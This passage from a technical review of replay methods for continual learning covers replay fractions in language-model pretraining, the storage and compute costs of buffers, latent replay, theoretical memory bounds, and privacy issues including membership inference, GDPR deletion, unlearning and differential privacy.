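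Replaying general pretraining text is unlikely to preserve a model's refusals, because web pages contain few examples of an assistant declining a request. The safety examples must also cover the kinds of request that matter. These experiments used short finetuning runs, so their fractions of safety examples may be too low for continual pretraining, as 1% replay of general text is.

### Replay fractions side by side

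The table lists the studies that measured forgetting. Rises in loss are in nats (natural-log units) per token, and a smaller rise means less forgetting. The studies used different models and test texts, so figures are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Model size | New data | Kind of shift | Replay fraction | Forgetting left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scialom and colleagues | 3B and 11B | Eight tasks | New writing and question tasks | 1% of each old dataset | Very little |
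| Ibrahim and colleagues | 405M and 10B | 300B tokens | English to other English text | 5% | Close to joint training |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 405M | 200B tokens | English to German | 25% | Close to joint training |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41M | 30M tokens | Web text to Arxiv | 1% | Loss up 0.22 (formula) |
| Bethune and colleagues | 1.27B | 30M tokens | Web text to Arxiv | 1% | Loss up 0.07 (formula) |
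| *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* | 1B | 200B tokens | English to French, then German | 25% | English loss up 0.28 |
| *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* | 6B | 200B tokens | English to French, then German | 25% | English loss up 0.10 |
| Thede and colleagues | 12B | 12.4B tokens, including replay | General to legal text | 10% | Loss up 0.125 |
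| Thede and colleagues | 12B | 12.4B tokens, including replay | General to legal text | 20% | Loss up 0.082 |
| Thede and colleagues | 12B | 12.4B tokens, including replay | General to legal text | 21%, chosen by RoD | Loss up 0.071 |
| Thede and colleagues | 12B | 12.5B tokens, including replay | General text to German | 32% | Loss up 0.077 |
| Atreya and colleagues | 3B | 31,729 passages | Older to newer Wikipedia | 20%, uniform | Accuracy down 4.0 points |
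| Atreya and colleagues | 3B | 31,729 passages | Older to newer Wikipedia | Up to 20%, scheduled | None measured |

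## Storage and computing costs

Replay needs storage for old samples and computing time to train on them again. Neither amount is hard to calculate, but researchers disagree about which one an experiment should limit.

### The size of a buffer

An uncompressed colour image takes three bytes per pixel, one for each colour value. A CIFAR-100 image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 bytes, and a buffer of 2,000 such images, a common size, takes about 6 MB. At 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, an image takes 150,528 bytes, so 20,000 of them take about 3 GB.

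A network's weights usually take four bytes each. ResNet-32, a small classifier often used on CIFAR-100, has about 460,000 weights, or 1.9 MB. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, has about 25.6 million, or 102 MB. The buffer is three times the size of the network for ResNet-32 and about 30 times for ResNet-50, though JPEG compression would shrink the larger ImageNet images considerably.

These sizes matter on a phone, a camera or a robot, where a program may have only a few megabytes of fast memory available. They also matter when a program keeps every sample from a long stream. A camera that stores one uncompressed 224-by-224 image per second collects 13 GB a day and 4.7 TB a year. A reservoir of fixed size avoids this growth, but it holds fewer and fewer samples from each part of the stream as the stream gets longer.

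Storing the same amounts in a data centre is cheap. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) quotes a cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month. At that price, the 3 GB buffer costs six cents a month, and the camera's full year of images costs about $95 a month. Text is more compact. At four bytes per token, 300 billion tokens take up 1.2 TB, which costs about $24 a month.

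### How much training replay adds

If a network trains on N new samples and a fraction α of all its training samples is old, the total is N/(1 − α), so replay multiplies the number of training steps by 1/(1 − α). It adds α/(1 − α) old samples for each new one, which is the weight λ derived in the introduction for mixed batches.

| Replay fraction | Training steps, compared with no replay |
|---|---|
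| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 25% | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Kotha and Liang give the same formula and consider the extra steps acceptable in finetuning, where computing power is rarely the limit, though it often is in continual pretraining. The formula also assumes that replay doesn't change the number of passes needed through the new data. But in finetuning experiments by Marek and colleagues, replay made it safe to use a high learning rate, which saved more time than training on old text added.

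The natural comparison for replay is retraining from scratch. Suppose data arrive in ten equal stages and the developer updates the network after each one, making a single pass over the data used for that update. The table gives the cost in units of one pass over one stage's data, assuming no replay in the first stage.

| Method | Tenth update | All ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1 | 10 |
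| 5% replay | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 25% replay | 1.33 | 13 |
| 50% replay | 2 | 19 |
| Retraining on everything | 10 | 55 |

Replay saves more computing over full retraining when the update is small compared with the old data. If a model has trained on 300 billion tokens and needs 300 billion more, 5% replay takes 316 billion tokens and retraining takes 600 billion, so replay saves a little under half. If the update is only 10 billion tokens, even 25% replay takes 13.3 billion, against 310 billion for retraining. In 1995, Robins found sweep rehearsal only slightly faster than retraining, but his whole collection had 30 items.

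### Which resource is scarce

Many researchers treat a small buffer as part of the definition of continual learning. Rebuffi and colleagues, who introduced iCaRL, required a method's memory and computing to stay bounded, or grow very slowly, as new classes arrive. Research that follows this approach tries to store more useful information in the same amount of memory. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation*, for example, notes that methods that select samples to store often need more than 20 per class, and instead uses a few synthetic images whose features represent the class.

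Prabhu and colleagues argue that computing constrains large commercial systems more than storage does. They estimate that the replay samples for an ImageNet experiment cost 66 cents a month to store, while training costs about $500. Their experiments therefore limited the computing at each stage but let every method keep all past data.

In the larger test, a pretrained ResNet-50 started with the 1.2 million images of ImageNet in storage and received another 1.2 million images, from 1,000 new classes, in 20 portions. For each portion, the model was allowed 400 training steps of 1,500 images. These 600,000 images equal a quarter of the number in storage by the end. A second test used 580,000 photographs of landmarks in the order people had uploaded them, with 100 steps per portion. Methods that needed extra calculations got fewer steps.

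Drawing stored images uniformly, or equally from each class, matched or beat every other method. Three selection rules that needed more computation did worse because each got only half as many training steps. Distillation lowered average accuracy by about one point on the ImageNet streams (54.9% against 55.9% with shuffled classes, 64.0% against 64.9% with classes in sequence) and by nine points on the landmarks (26.4% against 35.7%). On the landmarks, the final gap between replay and one form of distillation shrank from 11.4 points with 40 steps per portion to 3.9 with 400, so distillation suffered mainly from the shortage of training steps.

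The budget gave distillation slightly too few training steps. Prabhu and colleagues assume that a forward pass, which computes the outputs, takes half as much computation as a backward pass, which computes the gradient. A forward pass is then a third of a training step. Distillation adds one forward pass by the old network to each step, so it should have received three quarters of the steps, or 300, but it received 267. This could explain some of the one-point differences but probably not the nine-point one. With ample storage, a program could save the old network's outputs once, as Dark Experience Replay does, and skip most of the extra passes.

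Storage costs are negligible compared with the cost of the long training runs common in earlier work, but they are more significant with the short runs that Prabhu and colleagues recommend. They put the cost of their ImageNet stream at $10 a month for 400 GB of storage and $35 for one training run, so four months of storage would cost more than the run.

Cho and colleagues also argue that computing costs more than storage. An hour on a cloud machine with eight A100 processors costs over $30, more than storing a terabyte for a month. They varied the size of the buffer on CIFAR-100 from 20 images per class (6 MB) to all 500 (154 MB). The table shows average accuracy over ten tasks. Dynamically Expandable Representation adds a network for every task, and FOSTER doubles the size of the model. "Retraining" starts a new network before each task and trains it on the buffer and the new images.

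| Method | 20 per class | 200 per class | 400 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6% | 71.6% | 75.7% |
| iCaRL | 50.0% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 64.0% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| FOSTER | 66.2% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| Retraining | 46.2% | 70.0% | 78.9% |
| Weight Space Consolidation | 52.2% | 74.5% | 77.7% |

When the buffer holds 20 images per class, the two methods that enlarge the network beat plain replay by more than 15 points. When it holds 400, one of them no longer beats plain replay and the other leads by less than two points, though FOSTER takes four to five times as long to train.

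Part of Dynamically Expandable Representation's early lead over plain replay comes from counting only images as memory. A copy of ResNet-32 takes as much space as about 600 CIFAR images, so the method's nine additional networks take as much as about 5,400. Together with the 2,000 stored images, that is equivalent to about 74 images per class. Plain replay reached 63.8% with 80 images per class, almost the same as the 64.0% that Dynamically Expandable Representation reached with 20.

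Cho and colleagues proposed Weight Space Consolidation to counter the loss of plasticity they found with large buffers. After the first quarter of training on a new task, the method moves the 80% of weights with the weakest gradient signal halfway back to their values before the task. It then averages the weights over the rest of training. On CIFAR-100, it scored two to four points higher than plain replay in these settings and took about as long.

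Their set-up trains on the entire buffer in every pass, so a larger buffer requires more computation. During the tenth task, 20 images per class give a replay fraction of 26%, which multiplies the work by 1.4. With 400 per class, the fraction is 88% and the work grows eightfold. At that size, replay loses most of its computational advantage over retraining and is three points less accurate. A program can keep the work from growing with the buffer by drawing a fixed share of each batch from it. Cho and colleagues object that favouring new data in this way brings back forgetting, but the language-model results at replay fractions of 5% to 25% suggest that a moderate share can work well.

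In another experiment, a Llama model with about one billion parameters was trained on eight tasks in turn. Without replay, training took about 137 minutes and the average score was 0.35. Keeping 20% of the old data raised the time to 315 minutes, yet the score fell to 0.33. Keeping 80% more than tripled the original time, to 449 minutes, and raised the score only to 0.38. The extra examples took up almost no storage.

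### Replaying stored features

A program can reduce computation by storing the output of the network's middle layers for an image instead of the image itself. During replay, these stored features enter the network at the layer where the program recorded them, so old samples skip the layers below. *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning* (Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method for small devices. It uses features of real images, so it doesn't need a generator, unlike the internal replay of van de Ven and colleagues.

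The test used 391 short videos, each showing one of 50 objects, and a buffer of 1,500 frames. Each batch of 128 contained 21 new frames and 107 old ones, so ordinary replay required six times as much computation as training on the new frames alone. The table compares entry points in MobileNet, a compact network pretrained on ImageNet. "Computing" is the computation needed for a forward pass from the entry point to the output, as a share of a full pass.

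| Where old samples enter | Computing per old sample | Numbers stored per sample | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 100% | 49,152 | 77.3% |
| Middle layer (conv5_4) | 32% | 32,768 | 72.2% |
| Later layer (conv5_6) | 14% | 8,192 | 65.2% |
| Just before the classifier (pool6) | 0.03% | 1,024 | 59.8% |

Without replay, accuracy was about 56%. The middle layer is the best compromise here, losing five points of accuracy but saving a lot of computation. New frames still pass through all the layers, so the forward computation for a whole batch falls to 43% rather than 32%. The backward pass also takes less computation because it stops at the entry point.

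The saving in storage is less certain. Pellegrini and colleagues calculate that the middle-layer features take 48 MB, two thirds of the space of the images, but they assume one byte per number. Networks normally compute features at four bytes per number, which would bring the buffer to 197 MB, compared with 74 MB for the images. Storing middle-layer features therefore saves space only if they are compressed. Many of the values are zero, and Pellegrini and colleagues expect that a tenfold reduction is possible with almost no loss of accuracy.

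As with internal replay, stored features go stale when the layers below the entry point change, because the upper layers then train on inputs the network no longer produces. Pellegrini and colleagues froze the lower layers' weights after the first video but let their normalisation statistics, which rescale the features, keep adapting to new data. To find the cause of the five-point loss, they passed the original images through these partly frozen layers at every replay. Accuracy came close to that of ordinary replay, so most of the loss came from stale features rather than the frozen weights. Freezing the statistics too would have kept the features valid, but it gave lower accuracy overall.

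A latent replay app on a 2018 smartphone recorded 100 frames of an object in 20 seconds and finished learning the object less than a second later. The app stored 500 samples as activations from just before the classifier. Replaying activations from that point is the fastest option but the least accurate. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) applies latent replay to models that generate images from text.

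REMIND, introduced in *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2019), freezes the lower layers and compresses the features with product quantization, which cuts each feature vector into short pieces and replaces every piece with the index of the most similar entry in a learned list. A vector of 512 four-byte numbers takes 2,048 bytes. If it is cut into 32 pieces and each list has 256 entries, it takes one byte per piece, or 32 bytes in total. REMIND can store more than a million compressed samples, at about 3 KB each or less, in the space of 20,000 ImageNet images.

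*Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning* (2021) objects that REMIND stores a million past examples while iCaRL stores 10,000, and that any method could use the same compression. The second point is fair, since a comparison of learning methods should give all of them the same compression. But a device's memory is limited in bytes, so storing more examples is an advantage for REMIND where memory is the constraint. *Memory Efficient Continual Learning for Edge-Based Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses similar compression on small devices to store the same number of examples in less memory.

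Frozen layers keep the stored features valid but cannot adapt to new kinds of images. *ACAE-REMIND for Online Continual Learning with Compressed Feature Replay* (2021) reports that the resulting loss of accuracy depends on the layer where replay enters the network. Its method therefore replays features from a lower layer, so that more layers can learn, and compresses them more strongly because features from lower layers take more space.

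### How much memory continual learning requires in theory

Two theoretical papers examine how much information any method must store, whether in a buffer, in its weights or in some other form. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, call a method optimal if, after every task, its weights meet a chosen standard on all tasks so far. The method must do this for every permitted sequence of tasks with a common solution.

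Suppose a model has a single weight w. The first task accepts any w from 0 to 10, and the method sets w to 7. The second task accepts only values from 8 to 12. If the method stores only the 7, it has no record that 8 suits the first task and 12 does not. To find a value that suits both tasks, it must store the whole range from 0 to 10.

Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal method generally needs this kind of "perfect memory". It must be able to reconstruct at least one example of every distinguishable solution that earlier tasks have not ruled out. The proof mainly assumes that future tasks can be varied enough to make any of these distinctions matter. Perfect memory does not require keeping all the data, since two numbers describe the range above however many samples produced it. For a large network, the set of remaining solutions may have no such short description, and storing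 old samples is a practical way to approximate it. Knoblauch and colleagues see this as the reason replay tends to do better than penalties on weight changes.

"Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-Hard" (Knoblauch et al., 2020) proves that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets of acceptable weights are complicated enough, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Its example of a linear model with a limit on its errors is unconvincing, because each stored sample gives two linear inequalities, and linear programming can efficiently find weights that satisfy them all.

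Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, measure the required memory in bits. In their model, a learner visits k tasks in order. It can draw unlimited samples from the current task but carry only a limited number of bits to the next. One rule from a known class labels all the data correctly. At the end, the learner must have an error of at most ε on every task, with at least 99% probability. Let b be the number of bits that describe one data point, and d the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points its rules can label in every possible way.

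For some classes of rules, Chen and colleagues prove, every learner that visits each task once needs memory of at least a constant times

k · d · b / ε

Learning a single task takes roughly d/ε samples of b bits each, so in the worst case no method can work with substantially less memory than a buffer that stores a full training set for every task. The proof uses a sequence of tasks in which the last task determines which detail of the earlier ones matters. The learner cannot know in advance which detail that will be, so it has to remember every one.

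The theorem does not apply to every class of rules. Real tasks often share structure that lets a network work with much less memory, so the theorem does not contradict the good results that image classifiers achieve with a few exemplars per class. It also counts the weights as memory, and the weights that a ResNet-50 keeps from task to task already take up 102 MB. The formula's constant is unspecified, so an engineer cannot use it to calculate how large a buffer should be.

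The learner needs far less memory if it can go through the whole sequence of tasks several times. With c passes, memory of about (k/ε)^(2/c) · d · b is enough, ignoring smaller factors. For k = 100 tasks and an error of ε = 1%, (k/ε)^(2/c) is 10,000 with two passes, 100 with four and 10 with eight. Chen and colleagues' algorithm gives more weight in each pass to data that its earlier rules got wrong, then combines the rules by majority vote. Chen and colleagues also prove that most of the saving disappears if the learner must produce a single rule from the original class.

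Revisiting old tasks saves no memory if the learner has to store them, because the stored data count as memory. It can save memory when the old tasks recur on their own, as they do for a robot that keeps returning to the same rooms.

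## Privacy and legal limits on stored data

When a replay buffer holds photographs, messages or medical scans of real people, privacy and the law limit its use more than storage does, since even a large buffer costs only a few cents a month. Someone can steal the buffer or use it for a purpose that those people never agreed to. The network can also memorise samples that it trains on repeatedly, so an outsider can learn about those samples from the network alone. The developer may also keep the data after the permitted purpose or period has ended, which is unlawful in the EU even if nobody looks at the data.

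A hospital might train a network to find disease in chest X-rays, update it whenever a new scanner or group of patients arrives, and keep 2,000 old scans for replay. A thief who copies this buffer has the full scans and needs no sophisticated attack to recover them. Encryption and strict access rules reduce that risk, and a small buffer limits the damage. None of these measures affects what the network has memorised, and deleting the buffer later doesn't either.

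### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a sample tries to determine whether it was in a network's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a network was trained only on data from patients with HIV, for example, learning that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

The simplest attacks flag a sample as used if the network's loss on it is low. They often fail because many samples are so easy that the loss is low whether or not the network trained on them. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) uses a more precise attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many networks, some with the target sample and some without it, and records the gap between each network's two highest logits on that sample. The attacker then checks which group the real network's gap fits better.

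Suppose the target is an unusual X-ray. The gap averages 6 in networks that trained on it and 3 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and in the hospital's network it is 5. Modelling each group as a bell curve, the attacker calculates

exp(−(5 − 6)²/2) / exp(−(5 − 3)²/2) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5

The observed gap is therefore 4.5 times as likely if the hospital used the scan as if it didn't. An attacker who started with even odds is now 82% sure that the hospital used it. For an ordinary scan, the averages might be 6 and 5.9, because the network learns the same thing from many similar scans. A gap of 5 then gives a ratio of 0.9, which barely changes the attacker's odds.

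Carlini and colleagues attacked networks that had each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, trying to identify which images had been used. With false alarms limited to 0.01% of the unused images, the attack identified 1.5% of the used ones, or about 375 images for every two or three false alarms. The most exposed images were generally atypical, and some had wrong labels. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) similarly reports that, in networks that generalise well, samples far from the centre of their class are especially vulnerable.

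The rule for choosing exemplars affects privacy. Herding selects sets of samples close to the class average, while coverage methods and gradient-based selection are designed to include unusual ones. Storing unusual samples carries more privacy risk but can improve accuracy. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, found that storing samples the network has to memorise improves performance when the buffer is large.

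### Whether replay makes samples easier to detect

Many papers cite privacy as a reason to avoid buffers without running a privacy attack, and direct comparisons of replayed and non-replayed samples in the same network are hard to find. The closest evidence is in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), by Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues. They added test samples to the training data, stopped using them, and measured how well privacy attacks on those samples worked as training continued on other data.

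One experiment on ImageNet used samples that a network can classify correctly only by memorising them. The attack's precision was the share of samples it flagged as training data that the network had trained on, and guessing would give 50%. Precision took about 20,000 further training steps to fall below 70% for samples repeated ten times, but was below 70% within 200 steps for samples that appeared once.

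Researchers inserted made-up phrases into a speech recognition model's training data 20 times each and measured their "exposure", which falls by one each time the number of guesses an attacker needs doubles. Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps of training without the phrases, so an attacker needed about 330 times as many guesses. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, slightly above the level for phrases the model had never trained on. Small language models showed the same pattern. Unusual samples were forgotten more slowly than typical ones.

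Replay stops this fading for the samples in the buffer. If the hospital draws 10 of its 2,000 stored scans at each step, the model trains on each one every 200 steps on average. It doesn't train again on scans from the same period that were never stored, so their traces can fade. Replay therefore probably concentrates the risk on a small group of patients, and drawing equally from each class would concentrate it further on those with rare diseases.

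Other experiments are consistent with this but do not test it. Kozal and colleagues tracked CIFAR-100 images that a network typically classifies correctly only if it has trained on them. With a 500-image buffer, accuracy on these images dropped sharply after two more tasks, but it stayed high when the network could keep training on all the old data. A network without any buffer also kept some accuracy for a while, so avoiding replay does not immediately remove every trace of the old data. However, the experiment measured accuracy and did not run a privacy attack, and it did not separate the images in the buffer from the rest.

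In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) attacked agents trained through a replay buffer on three simulated control tasks. Using only the trained agent's behaviour, they identified single training recordings with over 84% accuracy and groups of recordings with over 97%. Shuffling transitions in the buffer therefore did not hide the recordings. But all the training data passed through the buffer, so the study offers no comparison with data that did not.

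A simple, direct way to test whether replay increases privacy risk would be to fill a buffer at random, train the network on several further tasks, and then run LiRA on the stored samples and on equally old samples from the same classes that were not stored. The selection needs to be random because a rule that favours unusual samples would make the stored samples appear to be at greater risk even if replay had no effect.

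Continual learning also adds a privacy risk that a single training run does not have. Jagielski and colleagues note that privacy attacks work better when a developer releases every updated version of a model, because attackers can compare versions. In their own experiments, they released only the final model.

### What EU law requires

The main rules are in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which covers information about identifiable people. Article 5 contains the principles that matter most for a buffer:

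- **Data minimisation.** Personal data must be relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.
- **Storage limitation.** A developer may keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for that purpose. Longer storage is possible solely for public-interest archiving, research or statistics, with safeguards.
- **Security.** The developer must protect the data against unauthorised use, loss and damage. The ICO's *A guide to the data protection principles* (2023) gives the matching rule in UK law.

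The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* states that organisations should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, and should keep storage periods to a strict minimum.

Under these rules, the hospital needs evidence to justify the size of its buffer. If 20 scans per disease preserve the network's accuracy almost as well as 200, the hospital has little reason to keep the other 180. Prabhu and colleagues propose keeping all past data because storage is cheap. That reason may be enough for photographs of landmarks, but it does not meet this standard for personal data. The hospital can argue that it needs to store some scans because replay performs much better than other methods in class-incremental learning. The research exception may cover a university study, but it is a weaker basis for a diagnostic tool in routine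 use.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, including when the data are no longer necessary for their purpose, when the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground exists, and when the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include legal duties to keep the data, public health, and research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair.

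The EU may soon amend the regulation. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that aims to cut businesses' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article would expressly let developers process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many already rely on this ground, but its use for training is disputed. The Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

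None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow. The privacy campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes" for AI. The new article could have limited effect on replay, because a legal ground for training does not by itself settle how many samples a developer may keep or for how long. Health data also need a separate justification under Article 9, which a legitimate interest alone does not provide.

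### One deletion request

Suppose a patient agreed to let a hospital train a neural network on one X-ray. The X-ray was added to the replay buffer in the third of ten training stages and is still there. After the tenth stage, the patient withdraws consent and asks for deletion, and the hospital has no other legal ground for using the X-ray in training. The hospital normally has one month to respond.

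The hospital will usually keep the scan in the patient's medical record, because the law obliges it to retain such records for years. The copies it holds for training have to go:

- the scan in the buffer, along with resized versions and backups
- its label, stored features and stored logits, if the hospital can link them to the patient
- copies held by a company that runs the training on the hospital's behalf

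The hospital can delete a patient's scan from the buffer only if it has recorded which patient each slot belongs to. If it also stores the average μ of n feature vectors, including the scan's vector φ, it can remove φ from the average by replacing μ with (nμ − φ)/(n − 1) before deleting φ. If the scan was one of only two examples of a rare disease in the buffer, deleting it halves the rehearsal material for that disease.

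The weights are harder to deal with. At 10,000 steps per stage and one replay every 200 steps, the network has trained on the scan about 350 times since the third stage ended. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent does not make that earlier training unlawful. The remaining question is whether the weights still contain personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case, so the weights may need changing in some networks but not in others.

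A model's weights can in principle store a large amount of training data. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks that reconstruct training data, describes work in which a malicious trainer hid training samples in a model's weights and extracted them later. Ordinary training is not designed to do this, but the attack shows that deleting the original files does not guarantee that the data is gone.

If the hospital has to remove the scan's influence, the strictest standard is exact unlearning. Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, define it as producing a model with the same probability distribution as one trained without the deleted data. The obvious way is to return to the weights saved after stage 2 and repeat stages 3 to 10 without the scan. That requires all the other data from those eight stages, so the hospital has made exact unlearning harder by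 keeping only 2,000 scans to minimise storage.

Özdenizci and colleagues designed a network that avoids most of this retraining. The program trains a sparse set of weights for each task and then freezes them, though later tasks may use them too. To delete a task, the program resets the weights trained on it and uses a replay buffer to retrain those that other tasks relied on. The researchers describe the result as exact, but the program chose and trained the later tasks' remaining weights while the deleted task's weights were in place, so some indirect influence could survive. The method also deletes only whole tasks, so it would not help remove a single patient's data.

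Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights without this guarantee. Störk tested a version for networks with fixed features that removes the part of the weights that a forgotten task depends on. When the tasks used nearly separate features, as with different pairs of digits, accuracy on the remaining tasks was 99.1%, compared with 99.3% after retraining. But when the tasks were rotated versions of the same digits and shared many features, accuracy was 37 points lower than after retraining. X-rays of different patients presumably share most of their features, so this approach would probably make the hospital's network less accurate.

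Deletion can also expose other people. Carlini and colleagues removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images most vulnerable to their attack and retrained. The attack then found 0.6% of the remaining images, compared with the 0.1% expected if their risk had stayed the same, because some of them had become the new outliers. Removing 5,000 random images made almost no difference. One patient's deletion is unlikely to matter much, but if the patients most at risk tend to ask for deletion, the hospital should repeat its privacy tests afterwards. It should also withdraw old versions of the network, since comparing versions from before and after a deletion can reveal whose data was deleted.

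### Generated samples and stored features

Generative replay, in which a model produces the old samples, removes the need for a buffer of real scans. It does not guarantee privacy, because the generator learned from real scans and may reproduce some of them. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes membership inference attacks against generative adversarial networks. In 2023, a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted more than a thousand training images, including photographs of individual people, from image generators.

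Replaying generated samples instead of stored ones can make deletion harder. A hospital can delete a scan from a buffer, but a generator trained on that scan spreads what it learned across its weights. Each new generator also trains on its predecessor's output, so a memorised scan can pass from one to the next after the hospital has deleted the original. Language models that generate their own replay text have the same problem if they have memorised passages.

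Latent replay stores the output of a middle layer instead of the image, and an attacker can sometimes reverse this step. In 2016, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained networks to reconstruct images from a classifier's features. They recovered colours and rough contours even from the higher layers. For text, John Morris and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could reconstruct 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. They also reported recovering full names from the embeddings of clinical notes.

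Features from later layers generally reveal less about the image, but Pellegrini and colleagues found that they work less well for replay. A hospital that stores features should therefore treat them as patient data, especially if it can still link them to a patient number.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one sample can affect what a program releases. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one sample. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

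P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less the output can reveal about whether a sample was present. The definition limits every membership attack, including future ones. If an attack wrongly flags a share f of unused samples, it can correctly flag at most a share e^ε · f + δ of the used ones. The table shows this limit for f = 0.01% and δ = 0.00001.

| ε | e^ε | Largest share of used samples an attack can find |
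|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.012% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.028% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.20% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 29.8% |

Setting ε = 8, a common choice in experiments, is weak protection on its own, because the limit it guarantees is far above the 1.5% that Carlini and colleagues measured when they attacked networks with no protection. The guarantee still has some value because it covers even the most unusual sample, whereas 1.5% is an average.

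The usual way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each sample's gradient and adds random noise to the total. *Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters* (2025) uses it as a baseline for continual learning. The noise lowers accuracy. When Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced the method in 2016, their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 73% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 80% without privacy. Carlini and colleagues cite the explanation that high accuracy on data with many rare cases requires some memorisation, which differential privacy prevents.

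Replay increases the privacy loss for stored samples, because the loss grows each time the program uses a sample. If a hospital draws 10 of 2,000 stored scans and 32 of 50,000 new ones at each training step, a stored scan is about eight times as likely to be drawn as a new one. Keeping the stored scan as private as a new one requires more noise or fewer steps.

If a program releases a differentially private summary of the old data once and generates replay samples from it, it can reuse those samples with no further privacy loss, as long as it does not consult the original data again. *Canonicalized Stable-List Replay for Private Federated Continual Learning over Language-Model Embeddings* (2026) takes this approach but states that its guarantee covers only the replay samples. Training on the new data needs a separate privacy budget, which is added to the first, so using ε = 4 for each gives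 a total of 8.

In July 2026, Störk tested a summary that records the main directions in which the old features vary and how much they vary along each. In his synthetic experiments with fixed features, a program drew random features with the same pattern of variation, and a saved copy of the old weights labeled them. Before he added any noise, replaying these features reduced forgetting as well as replaying real samples did. His loss measure averaged 1.71 with the generated features and 1.72 with real samples.

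The noise that differential privacy requires depends on how much one sample can change the summary, which is at most 2/n for n samples. With 600 samples, ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, the noisy summary kept almost the same directions, with a fidelity of 0.99, and a membership attack did no better than chance. With few samples, noise strong enough for the guarantee made the summary useless. One sample out of 20 can change the summary by up to 0.1, compared with 0.0033 for one out of 600, so the noise has to be 30 times as strong.

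It is encouraging that the attack did no better than chance, but this was only one attack on one kind of summary, and the formal guarantee at ε = 8 adds little. The saved weights that label the generated features also come from the old data and would need separate protection. The dependence on n is a larger problem for the hospital, which could summarise a common diagnosis with thousands of scans this way, but not a disease with 20 patients, whose scans are probably among the easiest for an attacker to identify.
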